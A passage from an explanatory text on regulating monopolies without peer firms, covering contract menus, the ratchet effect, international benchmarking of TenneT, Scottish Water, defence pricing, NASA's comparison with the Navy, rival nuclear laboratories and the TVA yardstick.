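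1.25 × (1 − e) = 0.125, so e = 0.9

The high-cost company's effort falls from 1 to 0.9, and the low-cost company's rent falls from 0.375 to 0.325. The menu looks like this:

| Contract | Cost the company must reach | Fee | Profit if β is 3 | Profit if β is 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 2.0 | 0.825 | 0.325 | −0.300 |
| Easy | 2.6 | 0.405 | 0.325 | 0 |

A low-cost company is indifferent between the contracts, so paying it a penny more on the tough one is enough to make it choose that one. If public money cost an extra 100 per cent, the regulator would care more about limiting the rent and would reduce the high-cost company's effort to 0.75 and the rent to 0.25.

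Here the menu leaves society £43,750 worse off on average than if the regulator could see β, a loss of less than 2 per cent of the cost of the service. A regulator might conclude that it can manage without other firms for comparison.

But this result requires the regulator to know the two possible values of β, the odds of each, and how much managers dislike effort. Suppose somebody invents the leak sensor, β is really 2.5, and the regulator has never heard of it. The company takes the tough contract, reaches the target with half the effort, and keeps 0.7 instead of 0.325. Its accounts show a cost of exactly 2, as the regulator expected, so the regulator learns nothing. Regulators learn what is possible largely by seeing other companies.

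The model also gives the regulator all the bargaining power, since the company can only accept or refuse the regulator's offer. Armstrong and Sappington say that economists assume this for technical convenience, not because it is realistic. In practice, a town's only water supplier can refuse an offer and expect a better one.

### What one peer would change

If a second company operates in another town and its β matches the first company's three times in four, the regulator can ask both types for an effort of 1 and attach a test to the easy contract, similar to Demski and Sappington's reporting scheme. A company that claims a β of 3.5 receives an extra £187,500 if the other company claims the same, and pays £562,500 if the other claims 3.

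As in that scheme, an honest high-cost company breaks even on average, while a low-cost company that lies gains £375,000 from the easier target but loses the same amount on the test. The low-cost company therefore earns no rent, and the high-cost company works at full effort again. No menu for a single firm can achieve this, because the regulator has nothing to check the firm's claim against.

The difference between one firm and two grows when the regulator and the company deal with each other for years. A regulator that could bind itself for five years would offer the same menu each year, and a low-cost company would collect £325,000 annually. Few regulators can make that commitment. Once the company chooses the tough contract in the first year, the regulator knows the company's β and has no reason to pay any rent in the second.

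The company knows that if it poses as a high-cost company in the first year, the regulator will treat it as one in the second, and it will earn £375,000 that year. To get it to choose honestly in the first year, the regulator has to pay it the rent for both years at once, £700,000, which means a fee of £1.2 million on the tough contract. A high-cost company then wants that contract too. Reaching the target takes an effort of 1.5, which its managers count as a £1.125 million cost, so it gains £75,000 and then refuses to work in the second year. Laffont and Tirole called this strategy "take the money and run".

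The regulator can stop it by requiring even less effort from high-cost companies in the first year, 0.75 instead of 0.9. Over three years that isn't enough, because the fee for an honest choice would have to be at least £1.25 million, and the high-cost company would take it however little effort the easy contract required.

The ratchet effect is a firm's reluctance to show good results, which made British utilities ease off before each price review. It is worst for a sole firm, because the regulator has little except that firm's own past results to set the next target with.

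Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, show that a second firm removes the problem. In their model, each of two firms has high or low costs that stay the same over time, and the two firms' costs tend to be alike. The regulator makes a new offer every period and uses whatever it has learned, as a real regulator would. In the first period, it applies the same kind of test to any firm that claims high costs, but with a bonus and penalty large enough to outweigh everything the firm could gain in later periods from lying.

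In the water example, a company would gain £1.875 million over five years by lying, ignoring interest. The bonus becomes £937,500 and the penalty about £2.8 million, and the regulator runs the test only once. After that, it knows both companies' costs and covers them without paying any rent. It doesn't matter that the regulator can't promise to forget what it learned, because the test has already made lying unprofitable. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche prove that this works for any number of years and for any correlation between the firms' costs, however slight.

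They also suggest that the result may explain why regulators mostly reimburse costs and rarely use yardsticks, since a yardstick is needed only in the first year. This explanation would be more convincing if many regulators had run such a test at least once.

The £2.8 million penalty is about a year's worth of the company's costs, and an honest company with an unlucky neighbour would have to pay it. If the law limits how much a regulator can take from a firm, the one-off test may be impossible, especially when the firms' costs are only loosely related or the regulator's relationship with them lasts many years. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche propose a long-term contract that repeats the smaller test every year, with a penalty of £562,500 each time. The contract survives even if both sides can renegotiate it, because whichever side is gaining from the test will refuse to change it. But it has to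 stop a losing firm from leaving. A series of one-year contracts would fail, because a penalised company would quit and the regulator would have no reason to keep paying bonuses.

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche don't worry much about firms' dislike of risk, because large utilities have many shareholders who spread their money widely. They point out that California was then asking for $9 billion from electricity companies, including the bankrupt Enron. That example seems to weaken their argument, since a bankrupt company may not pay.

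They also acknowledge the familiar problems of collusion and weaker incentives to invest, though a regulator can avoid the second by committing to a scheme before the firm invests.

### A rival who may come later

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that the possibility of a later entrant can give the regulator of a sole firm a substitute for an existing peer. The regulator asks the incumbent for its cost at the start. If the company claims a high cost, it pays a fee and is then reimbursed at the high level. If a new firm later enters and also has high costs, the regulator returns the fee with a premium. A company that truthfully claims a high cost breaks even on the fee on average. One that falsely claims a high cost gets its fee back less often, because an entrant is more likely to have low costs when the incumbent does.

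In the water company example, suppose there is an even chance that another company will open in a different town during the five years. The incumbent pays a fee of about £2.8 million and gets back £7.5 million if the entrant also has high costs. If the chance of entry is only one in ten, the fee is the same but the refund has to be £37.5 million, while the company's costs are about £3 million a year.

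The fee works even if the company can leave at any time or the two sides can renegotiate, but it requires a long-term contract. Under yearly contracts, a regulator who had already learned the company's costs would have no reason to pay the refund, so the company wouldn't pay the fee in the first place.

The model takes the chance of entry as given, which is doubtful where the government decides who may enter. In the one-in-ten case, the government would owe the incumbent £37.5 million if it licensed a second company with high costs, and nothing if it licensed nobody. It could also remove the uncertainty by setting up a second firm itself.

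Faure-Grimaud and Reiche mostly set aside how the regulator learns the entrant's costs. If more entrants may follow, the regulator can use each one to check the one before it, and can hold all but the last to zero rent. The last firm keeps its rent because no firm follows it, and a firm with a permanent legal monopoly is in that position from the start.

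## Comparators borrowed from other countries, industries and years

A firm with a permanent legal monopoly will never have a domestic peer, but its regulator can compare it with firms abroad, firms in other industries or its own past performance. Regulators have tried hardest to do this in electricity transmission, which carries power long distances at high voltage, because most countries have only one transmission company. In the Netherlands that company is TenneT, regulated by ACM. ACM's *Gewijzigd methodebesluit transporttaken TenneT 2022-2026*, the revised rules for TenneT's revenue, explains that comparing it with the regional electricity companies would mean little, since they run a different kind of network. Yet European law lets a grid company recover its costs only as far as they match those of an efficient and "structurally comparable" operator, so ACM still needs a comparator.

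### One grid per country

*International Benchmarking of Electricity Transmission by Regulators* (Brophy Haney and Pollitt, 2012) reports a survey of 48 energy regulators in Europe, Australasia and Latin America on how they benchmarked transmission companies. Of the 25 that answered, 13 used some form of benchmarking. Most of these compared unit costs or used an engineer's model of an ideal network. Only the Dutch, Finnish, Portuguese and Brazilian regulators used frontier methods, which measure each company against the best performers, and the Finnish regulator still set revenue by negotiation. The Brazilian regulator had 11 domestic transmission companies to compare.

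Of the 25 regulators that answered, 12 did not benchmark, and the reason they gave most often was that they had too few operators to compare. Estonia's regulator found no suitable comparators, and Ecuador's pointed out that the law allowed only one company. The share of all regulators that benchmark may be lower than 13 in 25, since those that don't had less reason to answer. TenneT and two other grid operators helped to pay for the research, which reached sceptical conclusions about benchmarking.

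### Seventeen operators in one model

European regulators have tried to make up for the shortage of domestic comparators by benchmarking operators from different countries together. The *Pan-European cost-efficiency benchmark for electricity transmission system operators* (2019), usually called TCB18, compared 17 operators from 15 countries for the Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER).

The consultants first limited the comparison to the work all 17 companies do, which is planning, maintaining and operating lines and transformers, and left out balancing the system and running markets. They then made the costs comparable by removing land, taxes and energy, assuming the same lifetime for each type of asset, spreading each investment over its life after correcting for inflation, and adjusting wages to the European average.

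To measure how much grid each operator had, engineers gave every type of asset a weight that reflected its usual cost, then added up the weighted assets into a single number called NormGrid. In the final model, operators got credit for three things: their NormGrid, corrected for the kind of land the grid crosses; their total transformer power; and the length of their lines, weighted for bends in the route and steel towers.

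The efficiency scores came from data envelopment analysis, which checks whether a mixture of other operators could provide the same output more cheaply. Suppose one operator spends €100 million a year on 20 units of line and 10 of transformers, and another spends the same on 10 of line and 20 of transformers. A third spends €120 million on 15 of each. Half of the first plus half of the second would provide 15 of each for €100 million, so the third operator scores 100/120, or 83 per cent. An operator scores 100 per cent if no mixture could provide its output for less, even if that is only because no other operator resembles it.

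The average efficiency score for 2017 was 89.8 per cent, which suggests that the operators could save about a tenth of the costs compared. The consultants excluded four extreme operators when setting the standard for the others. Another four operators set the standard, and the remaining nine were judged against them.

Operators could also claim special conditions that the model missed. A condition had to be outside the operator's control, last for years and cost it roughly 5 per cent or more of the spending being compared. Eight operators made 25 claims, and the steering group rejected 16 at once. TenneT said it had to build special pylons that reduce magnetic fields and suit the landscape. The regulators answered that all operators have such obligations, including those that had made no claim, and that correcting only for those who asked would bias the result. They investigated the other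 nine claims, but none led to a separate adjustment.

An earlier study of gas networks asked the companies to describe their own terrain, and CEER concluded that this encouraged them to answer strategically. TCB18 instead measured slopes, soil and land use from satellite maps. Any regulator of a single firm could do the same to avoid relying on the company's own account.

The operators were not persuaded. All 17 commissioned a review, Oxera's *A critical assessment of TCB18 electricity* (2020), which recalculated the scores under other assumptions:

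| Change to the study | Largest change in an operator's score |
|---|---|
| Better adjustment for price levels | 40 points |
| Another measure of the assets | 39 points |
| Another assumption about the effect of size | 30 points |
| Running and capital costs treated separately | 17 points |

The wage correction covered only about 6 per cent of total spending on average, so differences in the price of steel or construction could be mistaken for inefficiency. Oxera also found that the model compared some operators with peers up to 12 times smaller. Small errors in the data could change which companies set the standard. When Oxera tried stochastic frontier analysis, which allows for chance, it found no statistically significant inefficiency.

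Consultants working for the companies under comparison picked out these swings, which are the largest for any operator. CEER's own checks found that the ranking barely changed with the interest rate or the NormGrid weights. Both sides can be right, because they varied different assumptions. With only 17 operators and dozens of differences between countries, there isn't enough data to determine which assumptions are best. TCB18 may well be right that the industry wastes about a tenth of its costs, even if it can't show how much of that waste is TenneT's.

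### TenneT in court

ACM had used an earlier study that put TenneT's efficiency at 85 per cent. The Dutch tribunal that hears appeals against regulators found this score too sensitive to the assumed cost of capital to apply as it stood, so ACM added a margin of 5 points, raising the score to 90 per cent.

ACM had no new study in time for the next period, so *REG2017 Statische Efficiëntie TenneT* (2015) proposed reusing the old one, whose cost figures dated from 2011. ACM conceded that it could hardly establish whether TenneT had become more efficient since then. So it assumed that TenneT had met ACM's required target of 0.86 points a year, which brought the score to 93 per cent by 2015.

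TCB18 fared worse when the tribunal ruled on it on 4 July 2023. The tribunal accepted that ACM may judge TenneT by an international comparison and that the method is suitable in principle. But it ruled that this study was not careful, transparent or verifiable enough, and that using it infringed TenneT's right to defend itself. It ordered ACM to treat all of TenneT's costs as efficient. The operators probably contributed to this outcome by not agreeing to share their data during the study. Each saw only its own figures, although they later gave the full set to Oxera for the critique.

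A foreign comparator brings a legal problem that a domestic one doesn't. Ofwat can order every water company in England to publish its costs, but ACM can't order a Finnish company to do so, and a Dutch court won't let ACM fine TenneT based on figures TenneT can't check.

### Scottish Water and the English companies

Regulators can compare firms across a border more easily when the firms report the same kind of data. Scotland has had a single public water company, Scottish Water, since 2002, when the government merged three regional authorities. The merger removed two comparators, but the Scottish regulator could still compare Scottish Water with the 22 water companies of England and Wales. It required Scottish Water to file the same kind of annual return that Ofwat collected from those companies, put the figures into Ofwat's equations, and set cost targets based on the gap between Scottish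 Water and the others.

The first comparisons showed a very large gap. Scottish Water then cut its running costs by roughly 40 per cent within a few years. The merger must have produced part of the saving, since one company needs fewer offices than three, but we can't tell how much without an equivalent company for comparison.

Scottish Water's costs don't enter Ofwat's equations, so it can't loosen its own target by spending more, as Shleifer's rule intends. The English companies gain nothing by keeping their costs high to give it an easier target, because its results don't affect their revenue. But Scotland's regulator has to correct for islands, remote villages and many small treatment works, and the English data include few places like the Hebrides from which to estimate those corrections.

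The regulator also depends on the English data staying available. Ofwat dropped its overall service score around 2010 and stopped collecting the old annual return soon afterwards. Scotland kept calculating the score for Scottish Water, but the company could then compare itself only with its own earlier results and past English scores.

### Profit rates from other trades

Britain's Ministry of Defence often has only one possible supplier. No second British yard builds nuclear submarines, and the ministry can't ask a foreign navy's yard for a quotation. Under rules that Parliament passed in 2014, the price of a large contract without competition is

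price = allowable costs × (1 + profit rate)

The Single Source Regulations Office, a public body, recommends a baseline for the profit rate each year. It searches company accounts for firms that do broadly similar work, such as designing, manufacturing or maintaining equipment, and sell to independent customers. It calculates each firm's profit as a percentage of its costs, takes a middle value and averages over three years. The ministry then adjusts the baseline for each contract, for example to reflect how much of the risk of cost overruns the supplier bears.

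Other industries are a reasonable guide to profit because investors can move money between them. If making submarine parts paid 5 per cent and making railway parts with similar risks paid 10, investors would put their money into railway parts until the gap closed. Utility regulators apply the same reasoning when they use other companies' share prices to estimate the return a grid company needs. Moving money between industries doesn't bring the cost of a submarine into line with the cost of a train, so this method can be used to estimate a profit rate but not what the submarine should cost.

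The formula can reward high costs. With a profit rate of 8 per cent, a contractor whose allowable costs are £100 million earns £8 million in profit, and one that gets £110 million accepted earns £8.8 million. To counter this, the rules require the contractor to show that its costs are appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable, and many contracts split any overrun between the two sides. Judging whether a cost is reasonable still requires an estimate of what a well-run firm would have spent.

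The choice of comparison companies also matters. The baseline fell from 10.6 per cent in 2015–16 to 6.8 per cent in 2018–19, partly because the office had changed how it selected these companies. On £1 billion of costs, the fall amounts to £38 million a year.

### The firm's own past

TenneT told ACM during its consultation on the period from 2027 that it had no confidence in an international benchmark and that there were other ways to encourage efficiency. In September 2025 ACM proposed to stop using comparisons to set revenue for any Dutch energy network. According to Oxera's *Depiction of ACM's draft method decisions for gas and electricity networks*, ACM would reimburse the networks' costs, except those that are "evidently inefficient", plus a reasonable return. It would also monitor indicators such as connection times and cost per unit of output, comparing each network mainly with its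 own average over the previous three years, or with other networks.

ACM argues mainly that the move to renewable energy makes costs too unpredictable for a price fixed in advance. Brophy Haney and Pollitt had expected something similar, since grids that adapt to wind and solar power in different ways become harder to compare. Oxera objects that a network can lose money under the draft but can't earn extra by doing well.

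Comparing a firm with its own past mostly removes the local differences that complicated TCB18, because the soil, the customers and the old pipes are the same. But the firm's past performance also includes slack, so the comparison can't reveal waste that has stayed constant.

Comparing a firm with its own past also weakens incentives if money depends on the result, a problem known as the ratchet effect. ACM's indicators avoid this because they carry no direct payments. Suppose a regulator set a water company's revenue each year at its average cost over the previous three. If the company saved £1 once, it would keep the pound that year but lose about 33p in each of the next three, ending up with nothing. If it found a way to save £1 every year, it would keep £1 in the first year, 67p in the second, 33p in the third and then nothing, for a total of £2. Under Shleifer's rule, it would keep £1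 a year for as long as its peers did not match the saving.

A poor comparator does less harm to incentives if the regulator fixes the price in advance. Brophy Haney and Pollitt point out that even an arbitrary price, held for five years, might give managers much the same incentive as one based on a sophisticated benchmark. The benchmark mainly determines how the company and its customers divide the gains.

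### A network that exists only on paper

An engineer can also design the cheapest network that would serve the same customers and calculate its cost. Chile, Spain and Sweden have regulated electricity this way. This method doesn't need a second firm, and it leaves out inefficiency inherited from the past. The design might include the new leak sensor, but only if the engineer knows about it.

Brophy Haney and Pollitt report severe criticism of reference network models, because the score depends on the design of the reference network, which is usually "a black box". A real grid also grew over sixty years as towns moved and expanded, and no company could have built today's ideal version while meeting needs as they arose. In 2011 and 2012, ACM's predecessor considered using such a model for TenneT or comparing individual work processes, and found neither practicable. In its 2025 draft, ACM nevertheless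 returns to testing processes such as procurement and risk management.

The harder problem is that much of the information has to come from the firm. In the early 1960s British officials priced a contract for Ferranti's Bloodhound missile largely from their own estimates of the labour and overheads it would need. The officials had made a serious estimate, but Ferranti knew its own factory better, and the real costs turned out to be far lower. The profit came to light in 1964, and the company agreed to repay £4.25 million.

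For many years, Chile based the charges for local electricity networks on two studies of a model company, one commissioned by the regulator and weighted two-thirds, the other commissioned by the industry and weighted one-third. Companies had an incentive to commission high estimates, because every $3 added to the industry's figure raised the allowance by $1.

### NASA and the submarine Navy

Safety overseers face the same shortage of comparable organisations. In 2002 NASA was the only American organisation that flew people into orbit. That August it began an exchange with the US Navy to compare its safety management with that of the submarine force.

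The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of which was the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 men aboard. The Navy then set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that bring it back to the surface if it floods. It has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been fully certified.

The exchange produced its first report on 20 December 2002. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

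The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA had judged the foam by its own past flights. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with good enough pictures, and every shuttle it struck had come home. NASA had gradually come to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers also estimated the damage with a computer model, but they had calibrated it on pieces hundreds of times smaller. After consulting its own record and the model, NASA concluded that the crew was safe.

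The Board compared NASA with the Navy's submarine safety programme (SUBSAFE), the Navy's nuclear reactor programme and a company that checks military rocket launches. In the submarine programme, the people who set technical requirements don't answer to the managers responsible for budget and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle programme could grant itself exceptions to its requirements, and had done so for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items. The reactor programme had trained about 5,000 of its people in the lessons of NASA's own 1986 *Challenger* disaster, and the Board found nothing comparable at NASA. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, that alone could grant exceptions.

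The comparison with the Navy can't show what accident rate NASA should have achieved, because the Navy builds submarines in classes and keeps each at sea for decades, while *Columbia*'s last flight was only the shuttle's 113th. The Board also chose organisations with good records, so it couldn't tell whether others with the same habits had failed. The fall in the Navy's losses after 1963 is better evidence that SUBSAFE works, although submarines improved in other ways over those years. The Navy did show that an organisation with a dangerous machine and a demanding schedule can keep its technical authority separate and still do its job, so NASA's managers could no longer call that impractical.

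The timing illustrates the risk of making comparisons without requiring anyone to act on them. NASA had voluntarily sought out a well-chosen peer, and the first findings were written before *Columbia* took off, but it had no deadline for acting on them.

The table below rates each borrowed comparator on three tests. Its conditions should be similar enough to the regulated firm's to compare, the regulated firm should have no influence over its results, and outsiders should be able to check its data.

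| Stand-in | Similar conditions | Independence | Verifiable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operators abroad | Partly, since prices, terrain and legal duties differ | Good, though operators can resist the comparison together | Poor while the figures stay confidential |
| English companies for Scottish Water | Good after correcting for remote areas | Good | Good while England collects the same figures |
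| Companies in other trades | Fair for profit rates, poor for costs | Good | Good, from company accounts |
| The firm's own past | Very good until technology or prices change | None | Good for spending, but slack doesn't show |
| Engineering cost model | Depends on the designer's assumptions | Partial, because the firm supplies much of the data | Poor, since few outsiders can follow the model |
| US Navy for NASA | Loose, with similar dangers but different machines | Good | Good for losses, harder for working habits |

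## Creating a comparator: split firms, rival teams and public enterprises

A government that can't find a suitable comparator can sometimes create one. It can license a second firm, divide an organisation into units that do the same work, fund a rival team, or start a public enterprise alongside the private ones. Each option costs money, because two organisations need two sets of managers and often two sets of equipment.

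### The price of a second firm

Auriol and Laffont (1992) studied when a second firm is worth its fixed costs in *Regulation by Duopoly*. A regulator with two firms has two chances of finding one with low costs, which they call the sampling effect. It can also compare the firms and so pay smaller information rents. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, two firms that each produce half the output can also have lower running costs than one firm producing all of it.

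In the earlier example of a menu of contracts, the water company's cost without special effort was equally likely to be £3 million or £3.5 million, and society was £43,750 a year worse off because the regulator couldn't see which. Suppose the town could choose between two such companies, whose costs match three times in four. The regulator recovers the £43,750 by comparing their claims. The chance that at least one company has low costs also rises from four in eight to five in eight. An extra one-in-eight chance of saving £500,000 is worth £62,500, or £78,125 after adding the 25p that each pound of public money costs society. The second company is therefore worth £121,875 a year. Its fixed costs also come out of public money, so it is worth having only if they are below £97,500, about 3.5 per cent of what the service costs, and a second network of pipes would cost many times that.

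The sampling effect grows with uncertainty. If a new aircraft is equally likely to cost £10 billion or £20 billion, a second team is worth £1.25 billion, even without the benefit of comparing the teams' accounts. This is a good reason to duplicate the early stages of a project, when uncertainty is greatest and spending is still small. In 1986 the US Air Force gave two teams $691 million each to build and fly prototypes of a fighter, and in 1991 it chose Lockheed's design, the F-22. That choice also ended the comparison, since Lockheed had no rival for the production contract. To keep a comparator, the buyer has to go on buying from both firms, as the Air Force did with fighter engines when it split its orders between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney from 1984.

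Auriol and Laffont find that the regulator's lack of information generally strengthens the case for two firms if the government chooses the number of firms before they learn their own costs, and for one firm if it chooses afterwards. One likely reason is that firms that already know their costs can bid against each other for the whole contract. Offering the loser a share makes both bid less aggressively.

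In a related model from *Monopole ou duopole* (Auriol, 1993), the regulator can pay for two firms and then use only one. It doesn't always choose the cheaper firm, because it also counts what it must pay for a firm's information.

A second firm can be worthwhile even where one large firm would be cheaper to run and the government can't pay subsidies. *Regulated competition under increasing returns to scale* (Greve and Keiding, 2015) gives a numerical example in which the regulator of a single firm has to refuse service in the tenth of cases where costs are highest, because a lower-cost firm would otherwise claim to have those costs. With two firms, the regulator asks both for their costs, bases its terms on the higher claim and favours the firm that made the lower one. Customers still get less than they should, but the shortfall is much smaller. Whether this makes up for the extra fixed costs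 depends on the industry.

Splitting a firm that supplies two services helps the regulator only when the services' costs move together closely enough for each to serve as a check on the other. The economist James Dana showed in 1993 that if the costs are largely unrelated, the regulator does better to leave the firm whole. Good luck in one service then tends to offset bad luck in the other, so the regulator can predict the total cost more accurately than the cost of either service.

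The incumbent will probably oppose a new comparator because it stands to lose its rent. Laffont and Tirole argued in 1993 that ministers should allow for this opposition when they take advice. If a monopoly may have won over its regulator, ministers can be right to admit a competitor even when the regulator recommends against it.

### Regions and ministries

An organisation already has comparators if its units do similar work. Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*, contrast two ways of dividing an organisation. Before the Second World War, Ford had separate departments for production, sales and purchasing, while General Motors had divisions such as Chevrolet and Pontiac, each a fairly complete car company. The Soviet economy resembled Ford, with about sixty specialised ministries. China's economy has been closer to General Motors since 1958, because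 its provinces and counties each make most things for themselves.

In the model, every plant belongs to one region and one industry. A flood can hit all the plants in a region, and locusts can hit all the farms in the country. The governor should have strengthened the river banks and the agriculture minister should have stocked up on sprays, but the head of government sees only how much each plant produced. The head of government can usually compare a governor with a neighbour who has a similar mix of farms and factories, but the ministers for steel and mining have less in common.

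The value of comparing two managers depends on how much noise remains in one's results after allowing for the other's. If the luck of two regions has a correlation of 0.9, comparing them removes 81 per cent of the noise variance, the square of the correlation. If two ministries have a correlation of 0.3, comparing them removes only 9 per cent. Ministries would be easier to compare in a country where industries shared more of their luck than regions did. The choice of structure affects only the managers in the middle. Those at the very top and bottom face the same shocks under either structure, so their results are equally informative.

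Maskin and colleagues tested this on 520 Chinese state-owned enterprises from 1986 to 1991. They estimated each year's luck for several provinces and for three industries (machinery, chemicals and textiles), then compared the noise that remained in each. In 44 of 63 comparisons, both provinces had less remaining noise than the industries they were compared with. In the other 19, only one province did. These results favour regions, but the comparisons reuse the same few provinces and industries, and six years of data were too few for a formal statistical test.

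China used such rankings. Some counties judged township officials mainly by the profit their townships made on capital. Between 1977 and 1987, provinces whose growth had improved relative to others, such as Fujian and Zhejiang, also rose in the ranking of seats per head on the Communist Party's Central Committee. Anhui and Qinghai fell on both measures. These examples fit the theory, though the central government may instead have favoured some provinces with both investment and seats.

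Ranking officials on figures they compile themselves also encourages them to cheat. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, one of the five provinces in the study, admitted that the province's local governments had faked their fiscal figures for years. Self-sufficient regions also give up much of the saving from large specialised plants, which was the main attraction of the Soviet system.

### One railway compared with itself

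Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs most of Britain's railway tracks and signals, has no domestic peer. Its regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, gave each of eight geographical routes its own budget and targets for the five years from April 2019. The company then grouped its routes into five regions. Each of these units maintains track, renews bridges and deals with the train operators in its area, so they are more like Chinese provinces than Soviet ministries.

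The regulator compares the regions in its reports, and the comparison can prompt it to act. In November 2023 it opened an investigation into the Wales & Western region, where train performance had kept getting worse while other regions showed signs of recovery. Rising prices or a national shortage of engineers couldn't easily explain a decline in only one region.

The regions are only partly independent, however. They follow the same engineering standards, buy much of their material through national contracts, and depend on a head office that can move money and staff between them. Like water companies with the same owner, they can all make the same mistake. In 2008 the regulator compared the whole company with other European railways and estimated that it could maintain and renew its network for over a third less. Comparing the regions with one another could not have revealed a gap they all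 shared.

The effect of a ranking also depends on who benefits from it. In Maskin and colleagues' model, the head of the organisation ranks the managers and gains when they work harder. Network Rail's regulator is outside the company and relies on the board to pass the pressure on to regional managers. If a saving in one region leads the regulator to lower the budgets of the other four, the board has little reason to want it. A single owner of every company in Shleifer's scheme would have the same weak incentive. Regional managers may still compete for promotion or reputation. A financial penalty adds little, since Network Rail is funded largely by public money.

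### Two laboratories for one weapon

The United States paid for a complete second organisation to develop nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government opened another laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little on the hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) examines how the two have checked and competed with each other since.

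Livermore had instructions to work on designs different from those at Los Alamos. Its first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it began to succeed in 1955. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War and made warheads small enough to fit on submarine-launched missiles. Los Alamos also showed that one of Livermore's projects, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, wouldn't work.

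Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,032 tests, Los Alamos and Livermore could explode their weapons, so neither laboratory depended entirely on the other's opinion. Since then their designers have relied on computer simulations, which can't show that their own assumptions are wrong. The two laboratories use different codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. When their results agree, both trust them more, and when the results differ, the laboratories look for the reason.

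The National Academies committee asked what problems this had uncovered. For years the laboratories had used conflicting equations for how plutonium responds to pressure and heat. By examining where each approach did and didn't fit the data, they settled some of their differences and made their simulations less uncertain. They also disagreed about how much plutonium deteriorates with age. To make progress, both adopted a method from someone who had experience with nuclear fuel but not with weapons.

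Sandia, a third laboratory, makes the non-nuclear parts of warheads and has no American counterpart with its full range of expertise. The clearest mistake was a mathematical error in a safety signal, which Sandia's own reviewers missed. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, another outsider, found it despite not having worked on weapons systems. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. This suggests that a fresh view can matter more than equal expertise, at least for some kinds of error.

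Money and publicity made the laboratories less open with each other. Since about 2010, each laboratory's director has been able to ask a team at the other one to assess a weapon using its own methods. The team reports only to that director, and no funding depends on the answer. Directors told the committee that this worked because nobody won or lost. Some years earlier, the laboratories had competed to design a new warhead, and each had criticised the other's design in a large meeting that included their funders and the military. Both designs improved, but Congress cancelled the warhead, and the committee still found resentment from the contest in 2015.

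Reviews rarely led to major corrections. The National Academies committee attributed this partly to good designers and partly to preparation for the reviews, when people recheck everything and find their own mistakes. The committee looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear case, but without nuclear tests an error common to both laboratories could remain hidden.

A second team is therefore useful mostly because it is independent, whether it designs warheads or works inside a single AI project. Suppose each laboratory misses one serious flaw in ten. If they miss flaws for unrelated reasons, both will miss about one flaw in a hundred. If half of each laboratory's misses come from a shared computer code, both will miss about five in a hundred. The second laboratory still halves the number of flaws that get through, but one with unrelated methods would cut that number by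 nine-tenths.

Some observers told the committee that this danger was growing as staff moved between the laboratories and officials urged them to share codes. From 1956 Sandia had a branch at Livermore that took pride in designing differently from its headquarters in Albuquerque, and in the 1990s it relied on the two sites to check each other. It lost this internal comparator when it later combined their work into one programme.

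Organisations with a common owner can still compete. The University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore for more than fifty years while the two laboratories competed fiercely. Livermore's instructions to be different from Los Alamos seem to have mattered more than their shared management, whereas Network Rail's regions are told to follow the same standards.

The committee recommended that the laboratories keep separate design capabilities and different methods, and thought the benefits probably justified the cost. It gave no estimate of what the second laboratory costs, so readers can't check that judgement as Auriol and Laffont's model would require.

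### The Tennessee Valley yardstick

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933, provided the public yardstick that Roosevelt had promised the year before. In September 1933 it announced household electricity rates of 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month, 2 cents for the next 150, 1 cent for the next 200 and 0.4 cents after that. A typical household used about 50 kilowatt-hours a month, which cost $1.50 at these rates and $2.75 at the national average price of about 5.5 cents. Tupelo, Mississippi, became the first town to buy TVA's power, in February 1934.

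The private companies nearby responded, including Commonwealth & Southern, a holding company that owned utilities in Tennessee, Alabama and Georgia. It introduced cheaper rates for households that used more electricity, and its sales rose. Its president, Wendell Willkie, nevertheless became TVA's best-known opponent and ran against Roosevelt for the presidency in 1940.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in prices TVA caused. American households paid an average of about 4 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1939, over a quarter less than in 1933, but most of them lived far from Tennessee, and prices had been falling before TVA existed. TVA's most useful evidence may have come from the towns that bought its power, where households used much more electricity when it was cheap. Many in the industry had doubted that they would. That finding didn't depend on whether the price covered the cost.

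Willkie's main objection to using TVA as a yardstick was that it didn't face the same costs as private power companies. TVA paid no federal income tax and built its dams with federal money, and the towns that distributed its power could get federal grants and cheap loans for their lines. The dams also prevented floods and made the river navigable, so TVA charged only part of their cost to electricity. Suppose a dam costs $100 million. If TVA assigns half of that to power and pays 3 per cent interest, its customers have to cover $1.5 million a year. A private company that had to recover the whole cost at 6 per cent would need $6 million a year, even if it were just as efficient.

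A regulator could correct for differences in taxes and interest, much as Shleifer adds an allowance for hilly terrain. The shared cost of the dam is harder to correct for, because no calculation can show how much of it belongs to electricity and how much to flood control. TVA had to choose a figure, and its choice largely determined how efficient it looked. Its rate was therefore an unreliable measure of what private power should cost, but it still worked as a threat to private utilities, because customers who see a cheaper supplier in the next town don't much care who paid for the dam.

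TVA eventually replaced the firms it was supposed to discipline. The companies sued, and in January 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that they had no legal right to be free from TVA's competition. That August, Commonwealth & Southern sold its Tennessee electricity business to TVA and local public distributors for about $78 million. Most of Tennessee then had a single electricity producer, owned by the federal government.

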